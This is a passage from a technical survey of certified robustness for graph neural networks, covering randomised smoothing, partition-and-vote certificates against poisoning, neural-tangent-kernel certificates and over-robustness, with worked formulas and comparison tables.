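With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.95$, the certificate covers six insertions, since $0.9^6\times 0.95$ is about 0.505 and a seventh insertion would reduce it to 0.454. It covers 21 deletions, since $0.9^{21}$ is about 0.109 and has to stay above 0.1. For an attacker who makes $r_a$ insertions and $r_d$ deletions, the two arguments combine to give the condition

$$p^{r_a}\left(1-\frac{1-q}{p^{r_d}}\right)>\tfrac12.$$

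With the same values of $p$ and $q$, this certifies five insertions together with ten deletions.

Deletions are easier to certify than insertions because many of the noisy copies of the clean graph already lack the edges that the attacker might delete, so a strong vote is evidence that the GNN does not need them. None of the copies contains an inserted edge, so the vote does not show how one would affect the GNN's prediction. The certificate has to rely on the noise removing every inserted edge, and the probability of that, $p^r$ for $r$ insertions, does not depend on how confident the model is. Even if every vote goes to the top class, $p^r$ must be greater than one half, which limits the certificate to six insertions at $p=0.9$.

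The next table gives the largest number of insertions and deletions that the formulas certify at three noise levels. The second column shows how often a paper with four links loses all of them.

| Deletion probability $p$ | Copies in which a paper loses all four links | Vote share 75% | Vote share 95% | Vote share 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13% | 0 insertions or 1 deletion | 1 or 4 | 1 or 12 |
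| 0.8 | 41% | 1 or 3 | 2 or 10 | 3 or 27 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 3 or 6 | 6 or 21 | 6 or 58 |

Bojchevski and colleagues observed the same asymmetry in practice when they certified a GCN against changes to features. With noise that removed each word with a probability of 0.8 and added none, they could certify an average of about 18.7 word removals per node but only 2.1 additions. They also certified against changes to edges, and found edge insertions the hardest of all to certify. They concluded that none of the three GNNs they tested was really robust, particularly to changes in edges.

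One suggested use of the stronger guarantee is to check a graph that an attacker may already have altered. If the attacker inserted up to 21 edges, the owner sees only the altered graph, but the clean graph is among those that can be reached from it by deleting up to 21 edges. If the vote on the altered graph is still 95% at $p=0.9$, the certificate for 21 deletions proves that the clean graph would give the same prediction, so the insertions did not change it. The attacker can choose insertions that weaken the vote and leave the owner without a certificate, but cannot obtain a false one.

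### Sampling error and lost accuracy

No one can compute $q$ exactly, because a graph with thousands of edges has too many possible copies. Bojchevski and colleagues used 1,000 random copies to identify the top class and a million more to estimate its share of the votes. From the count, they calculated a lower bound on $q$ with 99% confidence. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, unlike those based on relaxations or solvers. If the owner tests 1,000 nodes, the bound on $q$ may be too high for about ten of them, although their predictions may still be robust.

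The number of copies also limits what the method can certify. If all 1,000 votes agree, the owner can be 99% confident that $q$ is at least 0.9954, which certifies 44 deletions at $p=0.9$. If a million votes agree, the bound rises to 0.999995 and the certificate covers 110 deletions. The certificate covers six insertions in both cases.

Each of the million runs classifies every node at once, so certifying all the test nodes of Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes, or about 0.54 seconds per node. Collecting the votes took almost all of this time, because the rest of the calculation does not depend on the size of the graph. An earlier method with a single noise probability would have had to check up to $n^4$ groups of possible copies for a graph of $n$ nodes. For noise that both adds and deletes edges, Bojchevski and colleagues showed that $r_a+r_d+1$ groups are enough.

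Lost accuracy is the more serious drawback. At $p=0.9$, a paper with four links keeps an average of 0.4 of them. In about two-thirds of the copies it has none, so the GNN can use only the paper's own words. At $p=1$, the smoothed model would ignore all edges, as an MLP does.

Bojchevski and colleagues trained their GNNs on noisy copies, which improved the certificates, but accuracy still fell as they increased the noise on edges. Noise on the words slightly increased accuracy, perhaps because it works like dropout, a common training method that switches off random parts of a network. In an experiment with noise on both edges and words, they deleted edges with a probability of only 0.4. Deletion noise alone cannot certify even one insertion when this probability is below one half. Their noise also added a few random edges, but insertions were still especially hard to certify.

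They also compared smoothing with the earlier certificates. Against edge deletions, smoothing certified many more nodes of a PPNP model than Bojchevski and Günnemann's method did with a total budget. They could not compare the two on edge insertions because the older method had not finished after 12 hours. For changes to features, smoothing was slightly better than Zügner and Günnemann's relaxation at certifying removals but worse at certifying additions. These comparisons are not quite fair to either side, since smoothing certifies a smoothed model and the older methods certify the original one.

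### Attackers who control whole nodes

Ordinary smoothing uses no information about how the GNN works, so it is widely applicable but pessimistic. In the derivation above, a single surviving inserted edge counts as a lost vote even if it is too far away to affect the target. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) improved on this in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* by using the fact that a node can influence the target only if its values travel there along edges. Their noise blocks some of these transfers at random, and the certificate depends on the probability that anything from the attacker's nodes reaches the target.

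A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose an attacker controls a single node and can give it any features. If nothing from that node reaches the target in a particular copy, the GNN's vote is the same as without the attack. If something gets through with probability $d$, the share of votes for the top class can fall by at most $d$, so the prediction is safe if

$$q-d>\tfrac12.$$

Suppose the noise blocks each edge with probability 0.7. A direct neighbour then reaches the target with probability 0.3, and a node two steps away, connected by a single path, with probability $0.3^2=0.09$. With $q=0.7$, the prediction is safe from the node two steps away ($0.7-0.09=0.61$) but not from the direct neighbour ($0.7-0.3=0.40$).

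This certificate holds however much the node's features change, so it covers much stronger attackers than one that allows only a limited number of changed words. Scholten and colleagues report that the guarantees are stronger for more distant attackers, as in this example. They also found that removing some edges from the graph in advance greatly improved the certificates, because it leaves fewer paths to the target. Like deletion noise, this helps by making the prediction depend less on the graph.

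### Splitting the graph

GNNCert, published in 2024, also uses voting, but without random noise. It divides a graph into a fixed number of parts, classifies each part separately, and returns the class with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns every possible edge to one part, including edges that do not exist yet. Inserting or deleting an edge can therefore change only one vote, so the result cannot change if the winning class has a large enough lead.

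The owner can count all the votes, so the guarantee is certain and needs no confidence level. With 50 parts, the owner also runs the classifier only 50 times instead of a million. But each part contains only about 2% of the edges, so about as much information is lost as under heavy deletion noise.

*AGNNCert* (2025) extends this approach to attackers who can change edges, features and nodes in any combination. This is harder because a new node may bring many edges with it, and these edges could affect many votes if a rule assigns them one by one. AGNNCert divides the graph in new ways and accounts for how values travel between nodes. The paper describes earlier certified defences as special cases of its method and reports better results than theirs.

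### One budget for all nodes

All the certificates so far cover one node at a time, but the owner of a graph may want to know how far an attacker could lower the accuracy over all nodes. Certified accuracy can be far too pessimistic a bound on that accuracy, because it counts a node as lost if any graph within the budget changes its prediction, even if the attacker would need a different graph for each node. A real attacker has to choose one altered graph and divide a single budget among all the targets.

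*Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) presents the first certificate that accounts for the attacker having to use the same altered graph against every prediction. It relies on the fact that a GNN's prediction for a node depends only on the surrounding part of the graph. Suppose 100 papers lie in separate parts of a citation graph, each has a certificate for two edge deletions, and the attacker can delete 12 edges. If each paper is certified separately, the certified accuracy at this budget is zero, because none has a certificate for 12 deletions. But the attacker needs at least three deletions near a paper to change its prediction, so 12 deletions can change at most four predictions, and at least 96 papers keep theirs.

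In a real graph, the surroundings of different papers overlap, so one deletion can affect several predictions. If each deletion is close enough to affect five papers, 12 deletions count 60 times in total. Changing one prediction still takes at least three of those 60, so the attacker can change at most 20 predictions, and at least 80 papers keep theirs. Insertions make the calculation harder because they can bring distant nodes into a paper's surroundings.

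The method works with different GNNs and builds on existing certificates for single nodes, so better individual certificates also improve the collective one. In experiments on several datasets, it gave much stronger guarantees than counting the individually certified nodes. However, it guarantees only how many predictions stay the same, not which ones, so the attacker in the example with 100 papers can still target any of them. A bank that wants to limit the total number of fraudulent accounts it misses could use a collective certificate, but it would need an individual one to be sure about a particular account.

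## Certificates against changes to the training graph, 2024 to 2026

Poisoning is harder to certify than evasion because each permitted change can lead to different weights. A proof has to cover every model that training could produce within the budget, and there is no simple formula for the weights that an ordinary GNN learns. The attacker may also change the training labels. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) show in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* that changing one label before training reduces a GCN's accuracy by 50% on the Karate Club network, a small social network often used as an example.

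The most widely applicable certificates divide the data and take a vote, as GNNCert does, but with a separate model trained on each part. They work without any analysis of the training process.

### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi developed this method for images in 2021. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends it to data whose items depend on each other, such as the nodes of a graph. If the labels may be poisoned, the owner divides them into $k$ parts and trains one model on each part, with all the edges. If the edges may be poisoned, the owner divides the edges instead and gives every model all the labels. In both cases, every model gets all the node features, which the method assumes are clean.

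A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a seemingly random whole number, assigns each label and edge to one of $k$ parts. The function takes the node's features for a label and the features of both end nodes for an edge, and the remainder after dividing its output by $k$ gives the part. Changing one edge therefore never moves another edge to a different part. If the owner instead sorted the edges and cut the list into $k$ equal pieces, inserting one edge near the top could push a different edge across each later cut and alter nearly all the models.

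Training must also be deterministic, for example with fixed random seeds, so that a model trained on an unchanged part always gives the same vote. With these conditions, $r$ changes can alter at most $r$ votes. Suppose class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes and another class $c'$ gets $n_{c'}$. In the worst case, every altered vote moves from $c$ to $c'$, which leaves $n_c-r$ against $n_{c'}+r$. The prediction stays the same if, for every other class $c'$,

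$$r\le\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-n_{c'}-t_{c'}}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and $t_{c'}$ is 1 if a tie between the two classes goes to $c'$ and 0 if it goes to $c$.

Suppose there are 80 parts, and 50 models vote for the winning class and 30 for the runner-up. Ten changes can reduce this to a 40–40 tie. If ties go to the original winner, the certificate covers ten changes. If they go to the runner-up, it covers only nine, after which the original winner still leads by at least 41 votes to 39.

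The proof holds for any type of GNN and for an attacker who knows everything, including the hash function. The bound already assumes that such an attacker can pick ten edges that fall into ten different parts. Inserting or deleting an edge counts as one change, and replacing an edge counts as two. To cover labels and edges together, the owner divides both into parts and adds up the two kinds of change.

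The certificate can never cover more than $k/2$ changes, even if all the models agree, so the owner wants many parts. This works well with large image collections. Gosch and colleagues cite a result on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, where 1,000 parts gave 50% certified accuracy against 392 changed labels.

### Too few labels and edges to divide

Citation graphs have far fewer labels to divide. Labelling 30% of the papers in the 2,810-paper version of Cora-ML gives 843 training labels. With 80 parts, each model gets about ten labels for seven classes. Gosch and colleagues also set aside half of each part to choose the best round of training, which leaves about five. An ensemble of GCNs trained this way has a clean accuracy of about 40%, compared with 78.77% for a single GCN trained on all the labels. With 100 parts, accuracy falls to just over 20%. Certified accuracy cannot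 exceed clean accuracy, so these ensembles have few correct predictions to certify.

Dividing the edges causes a different problem, which is that each model sees few connections. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so with 50 parts each model gets about 160, which can link at most 320 of the 2,810 papers. With more than 50 parts, the researchers found almost no connections left in the subgraphs. But to cover changes to 5% of the edges, a common limit in attack experiments, the owner needs about 800 parts with ten edges each.

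In these experiments, the ensemble became less accurate than an MLP with about 30 parts. Since edge changes cannot affect an MLP, a certificate against them is useful only if its certified accuracy is higher than the MLP's accuracy. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of single models without attack or partition. APPNP is a faster, approximate version of PPNP.

| Model | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | Cora | PubMed |
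|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 74.0 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 73.1 |
| GCN | 78.8 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 83.7 |
| APPNP | 85.1 | 72.3 | 83.4 | 87.5 |

A certificate for the GCN could improve on the MLP by less than five points on Cora-ML and not at all on CiteSeer, where the GCN does worse than the MLP even without an attack. The GCNs had only eight hidden values per node and used the same settings for every dataset, so careful tuning might improve their results relative to the MLP. The MLP also does much better here than in older experiments with fewer labels.

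### A certificate weaker than ignoring the edges

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presented PGNNCert, which uses partition and vote to certify against changes to edges, nodes and features. One version assigns each edge to a single part, so an attacker who adds a fake account with five links can alter five votes.

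The other version treats each link as two one-way links and puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same part. A node can influence others only through its outgoing links, so a fake account can alter only one vote, no matter how many links it has. But changing a link between two existing nodes can now alter two votes, because its two directions may belong to different parts.

Li and colleagues describe PGNNCert as the first certified defence of GNNs against arbitrary poisoning and report that it significantly outperforms earlier certified defences. They emphasise that it can tolerate up to 25 changes in node classification, which is the most that any method of this kind could certify with the 50 parts they used. To show that dividing the graph does little harm, they compare PGNNCert with ordinary GNNs on clean data, but they do not report the accuracy of an MLP. On Cora-ML, a GCN was 73%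 accurate and PGNNCert 68%. The figures were 86% and 83% to 85% on PubMed, and 66% and 67% on Citeseer.

Gosch and colleagues ran PGNNCert's published code on its own data splits, with 60 parts, and compared it with an MLP, which ignores edges. PGNNCert's certified accuracy was below the MLP's accuracy on every dataset. PGNNCert's proof against edge changes is still valid, but someone worried only about false edges would get a stronger guarantee by discarding the edges, without having to train 60 models. Gosch and colleagues tested only the version that groups links by node, because the two versions perform similarly against edge changes.

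PGNNCert's wider claims are harder to judge by this standard, because an attacker who changes the features of labelled nodes can also harm an MLP. Gosch and colleagues object that PGNNCert's guarantee for features applies only to classifying whole graphs. In node classification, every node is present in every part, so a labelled paper with altered words would be a training example for all the models. For whole graphs, Li and colleagues report that with five edge changes on Proteins, a collection of protein graphs, the version that divides edges certified 51.8% of the test graphs, compared with 20.5% for an older voting method. This comparison also lacks a baseline that ignores edges.

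### Filling the gaps with a model's own guesses

Gosch and colleagues' own method, ST-GPA, gives each model extra training data. To protect against false labels, it first spreads the few labels in a part along the edges of the graph. Let $Y$ be a table with a row for each node and a column for each class, containing a 1 for the class of each labelled node in this part and zeros elsewhere. Starting from $S^{(0)}=Y$, the method repeats

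$$S^{(i+1)}=\alpha\,D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}S^{(i)}+(1-\alpha)\,Y,$$

where $D$ holds each node's number of links and $\alpha$ is 0.9. Suppose two papers link only to each other and one of them has the label "theory". Their scores for theory settle at about 0.53 and 0.47, and their scores for all other classes stay at zero, so the second paper is a good candidate for the same label.

ST-GPA gives pseudo-labels to the 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class. It then trains a GNN on the real labels and pseudo-labels, adds the GNN's 50 most confident predictions per class, and trains the final model. It spreads labels along the edges first because this requires no training, whereas a GNN trained on ten labels makes poor guesses. On Cora-ML, 50 to 200 pseudo-labels per class worked well, but with 600 or more, too many were wrong.

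All of this happens separately within each part. A false label can therefore corrupt hundreds of pseudo-labels in its own part, but it changes only one vote, so the theorem still applies.

ST-GPA adds pseudo-edges to protect against false edges. It trains a GNN on a part's few real edges and all the labels, then links the pairs of nodes that the GNN most confidently assigns to the same class. A second GNN, trained on the enlarged graph, casts the part's vote. The method avoids scoring every pair of nodes in every part by sorting the nodes of each class by confidence and working down from the highest-confidence pairs.

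These additions restored most of the lost accuracy. In a comparison of three types of GNN, clean accuracy rose to about 80% when the method divided labels, 76% when it divided edges and 67% when it divided both. Certified accuracy also fell more slowly as the budget grew, because models that are right more often also agree more often. For NodeFormer, a graph transformer, the researchers report that certified accuracy rose from 20% to over 70% when the labels were divided into 40 parts. Protection against both kinds of poisoning works only on larger graphs such as PubMed, because smaller graphs can be divided into only about ten parts, and even one false label or edge then leaves hardly any usable certified accuracy.

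The certificates against edge changes beat the MLP, but it is unclear how much the models still use the real edges. On Cora-ML with 800 parts, each model has about ten real edges, and the method may add up to 20 times as many pseudo-edges as the original graph had edges, or about 160,000. The first GNN in each part is then close to an MLP, so the pseudo-edges mostly reflect what it has learned from words and labels. Gosch and colleagues argue that the guarantee keeps improving as $k$ grows without limit, but with enough parts, most contain no real edges. A single classifier that used only its own pseudo-edges would be immune to all edge changes without any vote. The experiments compare ST-GPA with an MLP without pseudo-edges, so they don't show whether such a classifier would be just as accurate.

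Both kinds of extra data rely on homophily. On synthetic graphs, the method began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well once that share passed 70%. Cora and Citeseer are above that level, but in many other graphs linked nodes often belong to different classes, so both label spreading and pseudo-edges would mislead the models.

Computing time depends on what the owner divides. Protecting labels takes about 6 seconds per part on Cora-ML and 41 seconds on arXiv, so it is practical on large graphs. Protecting edges requires much more computation. On arXiv, one part takes about 68 seconds even when there are only as many pseudo-edges as real edges, and the method usually needs more pseudo-edges than that. Covering changes to 5% of arXiv's 1.17 million edges would require at least 117,000 parts, which would take about three months on the researchers'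 hardware. The parts can run in parallel, but Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that their edge certificate does not scale to graphs of this size.

No one knows how much the certificates understate the true robustness of these ensembles. Gosch and colleagues trained the ensemble on a graph that Meta-PGD had poisoned against an ordinary GCN, and the ensemble's accuracy hardly changed. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, 40 changes made with Metattack lowered PGNNCert's accuracy on Cora-ML from 67.5% to 66.1%. Both are transfer attacks, which also failed against many defences that were later broken. An adaptive gradient attack would have to compute gradients through the training of hundreds of models and account for which part each new edge falls into. Gosch and colleagues say no established method can do this.

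### Certificates for infinitely wide networks

Another approach analyses the training itself, but for an idealised network. As the layers of a neural network become wider, its training becomes easier to predict. In the limit of infinite width, a GNN trained with a suitable loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier. For two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the SVM assigns node $t$ to the class given by the sign of

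$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training node $i$ and $m$ is the number of labelled nodes. The number $Q_{ti}$ comes from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network's outputs for two nodes respond to small changes in its weights. Training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$, each between 0 and a fixed limit $C$.

Suppose three labelled papers all have label $+1$, and their kernel values with the target are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose also that $C$ is so small that training always sets every $\alpha_i$ to $C$. The sum is then $1.5C$. Flipping the most influential label reduces it to $0.3C$, so no single flip can change the prediction. Flipping the two most influential labels reduces it to $-0.7C$, which changes the prediction.

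The $\alpha_i$ usually change as well when the SVM trains on different labels. But training an SVM is a convex problem, and equations and inequalities describe its solution exactly. LabelCert, the method of Sabanayagam and colleagues, adds these conditions as constraints to the attacker's problem. This merges the two nested problems into one, which a solver can solve exactly.

They certified several GNNs on a two-class version of Cora-ML with ten labels per class. With one label changed, they certified 79.1% of nodes as correct and robust for APPNP and 52.8% for GraphSAGE, both GNNs, but only 22.7% for an MLP, which ignores the edges. Using the edges therefore helps protect against false labels.

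They also calculated how many of 50 test predictions a single set of label changes could alter. When the attacker could change four of the 20 labels, they could not certify any individual node, but more than 40% of the predictions were certain to stay the same for every GNN shown. For some models, this share levelled off as the attacker changed more labels. For APPNP, it dropped by 27 percentage points between one and two changes, but by less than one point between four and five. The cause is still unclear.

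Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, used the same approach against changes to node features. Their method, QPCert, also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the node to be classified. Changing features alters the kernel values themselves, so QPCert calculates the range of possible values for each and assumes the attacker can choose any value within it, which makes the certificate pessimistic. The researchers compared the certificate with an actual attack and found that the two bounds were close for small changes but further apart for larger ones.

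Neither method covers changes to edges. For a real network of width $w$, the difference from the SVM shrinks only in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, and only with high probability. Increasing the width from 1,000 to one million reduces the difference by a factor of about 16. The GCNs in the ST-GPA experiments had a width of eight, and these certificates prove nothing about networks that small.

For label changes with two classes, the solver also needs three yes-or-no variables per labelled node, and more if there are more classes. Sabanayagam and colleagues put the practical limit at graphs the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer, with 10 or 20 labels per class. In this narrow setting, ST-GPA does about as well as LabelCert. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, ST-GPA certified 66.5% of nodes against changes to 5% of the labels and 36.2% against changes to 10%, while LabelCert certified 68.7% and 32.6%.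 ST-GPA's figure for 5% varied by 17.8 points between runs, so the comparison at 5% is inconclusive. A voting method like ST-GPA can certify more nodes than an exact method like LabelCert because the two certify different models.

### Fake nodes

On many platforms, attackers can create accounts more easily than they can change links between other users. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who adds a limited number of nodes, each with any features and a limited number of edges. It uses randomised smoothing, which certifies insertions only if the noise is likely to remove all of them.

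Suppose the attacker adds ten nodes with five edges each. If the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.95, all 50 fake edges disappear in only $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, of the copies, but the proof requires more than half. If the noise instead deletes whole nodes with the same probability, all ten fake nodes disappear in $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Lai and colleagues combine both kinds of noise. In one experiment with an attack of this size, they report a certified accuracy of 35%, while two older methods adapted to the same task certified nothing.

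Noise this strong also leaves many genuine nodes with no neighbours, so for poisoning attacks the researchers developed a version that leaves isolated nodes out of the prediction. This raised certified accuracy to 55%. Each vote requires training a new model on a noisy copy of the graph, so collecting the million votes used for some evasion certificates would be impractical. The guarantee is probabilistic and does not cover changes to edges between existing nodes.

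Li and colleagues compared PGNNCert with Lai and colleagues' method against fake nodes that had five edges each. The version of PGNNCert that groups links by node certified more than both versions of Lai and colleagues' method, and the version that divides edges certified more than one of them but less than the other. An MLP would again be a useful baseline, because if the fake nodes have no training labels, as Li and colleagues assume, an MLP trained on the labelled nodes never uses them, and its accuracy stays the same however many the attacker adds. An MLP's accuracy was 68% to 74% on four citation graphs in the data splits Gosch and colleagues used. The comparison with Lai and colleagues' 55% is only rough, because an MLP's accuracy depends heavily on the number of labels.

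## Whether certificates can end the cycle

In their paper on ST-GPA, Gosch and colleagues write that heuristic defences are at "continual risk" from better attacks, and they give this as the reason for developing certificates. Written out in full, the argument that certificates can end the cycle of defences and attacks has four premises:

1. A failed attack never shows that a model is robust.
2. A certificate covers every change within its budget, including changes that only a future attack would find.
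3. Real attackers make only the kinds of change that the certificate covers.
4. The certified budgets are large enough to matter.

The first two premises hold up well. Most of the difficulty lies in the other two.

### Failed attacks as evidence

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* pointed out in 2020 that even when all current attacks fail, a harmful graph may still exist. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) still describes most defences as heuristics against specific types of attack, and says new attacks may get around them.

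A defence without a proof can still be worth having. Adversarial training is the best example, because it has lasted better than the filters did. It still helped against EvA, an attack that searches in a way the training was not designed for.

However, the first premise is only that failed attacks can't show which heuristic defences will last or how much accuracy will remain, not that every such defence will collapse. EvA lowered the best earlier estimate of accuracy under attack by ten points for an adversarially trained GPRGNN, although the model was the same.

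The benefit of adversarial training also varies widely between experiments. In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, Wang, Pang and Dong (2023) retrained a GCN on a version of Cora altered by their own attack. Accuracy rose from 73% to 76% under one version of the attack and from 71% to 73% under another, but accuracy on the clean graph fell from 84% to 73% and 72% respectively. The retrained models did slightly better on the attacked graph than on the clean one, which suggests they had adapted to one particular altered graph. A GCN is also the kind of inflexible model that gained little from adversarial training in other studies.

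### What the proof applies to

The second premise is true by definition. A future attack is another way of choosing a graph from the permitted set, so it can't succeed where the proof holds.

But the proof has to cover the system that people actually use. Randomised smoothing, for example, guarantees only the result of the vote, and *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* tests the underlying GNN separately with attacks. An owner who certifies the vote but then runs the GNN only once per prediction to save time has no guarantee.

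Sampling causes a less obvious mismatch. In the earlier example with a deletion probability of 0.9, the certificate for six insertions guaranteed the top class at least 50.5% of the votes over all possible noisy copies, but the owner can only draw some of them. With 1,000 copies, a class with a true share of 50.5% gets less than half the votes about 36% of the time. If all the other votes go to one class, the owner then returns the wrong answer even though the certificate is correct. With a million copies, the chance of this is negligible.

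The usual remedy is to abstain when the lead is too small to be statistically reliable. An attacker within the budget then has almost no chance of causing a wrong answer, but may still cause an abstention. Someone has to handle these cases, and a fair evaluation should not count them as correct.

These conditions don't refute the premise, because the owner can meet them in advance. Using more copies reduces the sampling error, and certificates based on splitting the graph or on an exact solver have no sampling error. A heuristic defence, by contrast, fails if someone finds a better attack, which its owner can't control.

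### What attackers change

Most certificates for graphs guarantee that a prediction will hold against a set number of edge changes, but an attacker may find it easier to change a feature, such as the length of a username in the Amazon data. A certificate that covers only edges would not protect against this. In wider tests on Amazon and Yelp, Liu and colleagues found that changing a single feature altered up to 75.8% of predictions.

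The comparison between GNNs and MLPs also depends on what the attacker changes. Against edge changes, some poisoning certificates guarantee GNNs less accuracy than an MLP achieves. Against poisoned node features, however, Gosch and colleagues found with QPCert that GNNs had much higher certified accuracy than an MLP, even when the attacker could alter every labelled node. Edges helped by giving the model other evidence about a node, but they also spread the effects of the poisoned features. On synthetic graphs, adding edges raised certified accuracy against small feature changes and lowered it considerably against large ones.

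Researchers can respond by certifying more kinds of change, as *AGNNCert* does, but covering large changes requires splitting the graph into many parts and lowers accuracy on the clean graph. A broader certificate still covers only the changes that its designers thought to include.

A set of permitted changes can also be too large. Liu and colleagues checked a GNN on MUTAG, a collection of molecules, and found that adding or deleting one edge produced a false positive in 12.7% of cases. Such a change can easily result in a structure that is not a valid molecule. Robustness to impossible molecules has little practical value, but a verifier that allows every edge change has to check them too.

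### Changes that alter the right answer

A more serious problem arises when the permitted changes include some that should change the prediction. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens by comparing each model with a reference classifier whose predictions are taken as correct. Suppose both agree on the clean graph. If a change alters the model's prediction but not the reference classifier's, the changed graph is an adversarial example. If it alters the reference classifier's prediction but not the model's, the model is over-robust, meaning it keeps an answer that has become wrong.

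No one has a perfect reference classifier for a citation graph, so the researchers generated synthetic graphs from known probabilities. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes of the same class had a 0.63% chance of sharing an edge, and two nodes of different classes had a 0.15% chance. These values give each node about as many links of each kind as in Cora. Every node also had 21 random features, whose averages differed between the classes by $K$ standard deviations. The researchers could calculate exactly the most likely class of any node added to a graph, which served as the reference.

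The calculation shows why a few edges matter so much. Each neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of its own class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. With $K=1$, typical features multiply the odds in favour of the correct class by only about 1.6. A node with typical features, three neighbours from its own class and one from the other therefore has odds of about $4.2^2\times 1.6$, or 29 to 1, in favour of its own class. If an attacker adds two neighbours from the other class, the odds fall to 1.6 to 1. After a third, they are about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the other class, so even the best possible classifier would change its answer.

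The next table gives the percentage of new nodes whose most likely class changed after links to the other class were added. The second column shows the accuracy of the best possible classifier without the edges, and the third shows its accuracy with them.

| $K$ | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and edges | One link added | Three links added | As many as the node had | Two more than the node had |
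|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

The last column uses the budget from the original Nettack experiments. When edges matter for classification, that budget lets an attacker change the most likely class of nearly every node. Smaller budgets cause the same problem for fewer nodes. Limiting the changes at each node therefore helps, though no one knows where to set the limits on real data.

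All the GNNs that Gosch and colleagues tested were over-robust. At $K=0.5$, with as many changes allowed as the node had links, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness lay beyond the point where the most likely class had changed. The attack was deliberately weak, linking the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. Under Nettack, the figure was 11.4%. Using the known labels of neighbours at prediction time reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy on the test nodes.

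Certificates can make this problem worse, because a model scores well by giving the same answer everywhere in the permitted set. If a model at $K=1$ had a certificate against three edge changes for every node, its answer would differ from the most likely class for about 47% of the nodes on the altered graphs used for the table. An MLP is the extreme case, because its predictions don't depend on edges.

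However, an important limit of the experiment is that each node in its synthetic graphs gets its class before its edges, so adding edges later doesn't change the class. It changes which class the evidence supports, but only if all the edges are assumed to be genuine. If someone adds false citations to a machine-learning paper, the paper is still about machine learning, and a model that ignores the false citations is right. Gosch and colleagues describe an opposite case, in which an attacker takes over an honest user's account. The account's new links are then real evidence of malicious activity, and a model that keeps its old answer has missed the attack. An edge budget doesn't distinguish between these cases, so whoever sets it has to decide which is more likely.

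Evidence from real graphs is indirect. On Cora-ML, under a version of the weak attack, a GCN's prediction for a typical paper with one link stayed the same after more than ten edge changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most robust predictions of this kind are over-robust, but they could not test this without a reference classifier.

### Certified budgets next to attack budgets

The fourth premise is the weakest when the attacker can add edges. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* reports that a smoothed GCN classified 38.3% of the test nodes in Citeseer correctly without any attack, but its certified accuracy was 15.6% against one added edge and 1.9% against two. Without smoothing, GCNs in the same study classified about 72% correctly, and the least robust of them still classified 45.3% correctly after an attack with a budget of 25%. Smoothing therefore reduced accuracy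 more than this attack did, and the guarantee it provided hardly extended beyond one edge.

The two models are different, though, and 45.3% is only an upper bound on the unsmoothed GCN's accuracy. The attacker in that test also had to choose one altered graph for all nodes, while the certificate assumes a separate worst case for each. The accuracy lost to certification may therefore be smaller than the comparison suggests.

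PGNNCert has both an attack result and a certificate. It was still 66.1% accurate after Li and colleagues made 40 changes with Metattack, but its certificate covers at most 25 changes. Its worst-case accuracy at 40 changes is therefore between 0% and 66.1%, and the upper figure is probably too optimistic because it comes from a transfer attack.

The gap was much narrower for the two 2019 certificates that rely closely on a model's equations, but one does not cover changes to edges and the other does not cover ordinary GCNs.

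A wide gap also makes it hard to compare models. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) tested the same GNNs with smoothing certificates and with attacks, and the two rankings differed. For most nodes, the certificates did not cover even one added edge. A model that does well against so few changes may do badly when an attacker makes many. The paper concludes that certificates complement attacks in an evaluation but can't yet replace them.

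Certificates with small budgets can still be useful. In the synthetic graphs with $K=1$, three added links changed the most likely class of nearly half the nodes. If citation graphs are similar, a certificate against one or two false links covers much of the range in which a typical node's prediction should stay the same, though nodes with dozens of links would need larger budgets. Very few nodes have even this much protection in the smoothed GCN on Citeseer, which is a bigger problem than the size of the budget.

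The loss of accuracy may not be inevitable either. Gosch and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier for a newly added node can also be perfectly robust, provided that robustness requires the prediction to change whenever the node's most likely class does. No one knows the best possible classifier for a real graph, but the proof suggests that the accuracy lost through noise or splitting comes from today's certification methods rather than from robustness itself.

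### Attacks that use or target certificates

Two groups have turned certificates to an attacker's advantage. Neither attack disproves a guarantee, but they do harm in different ways.

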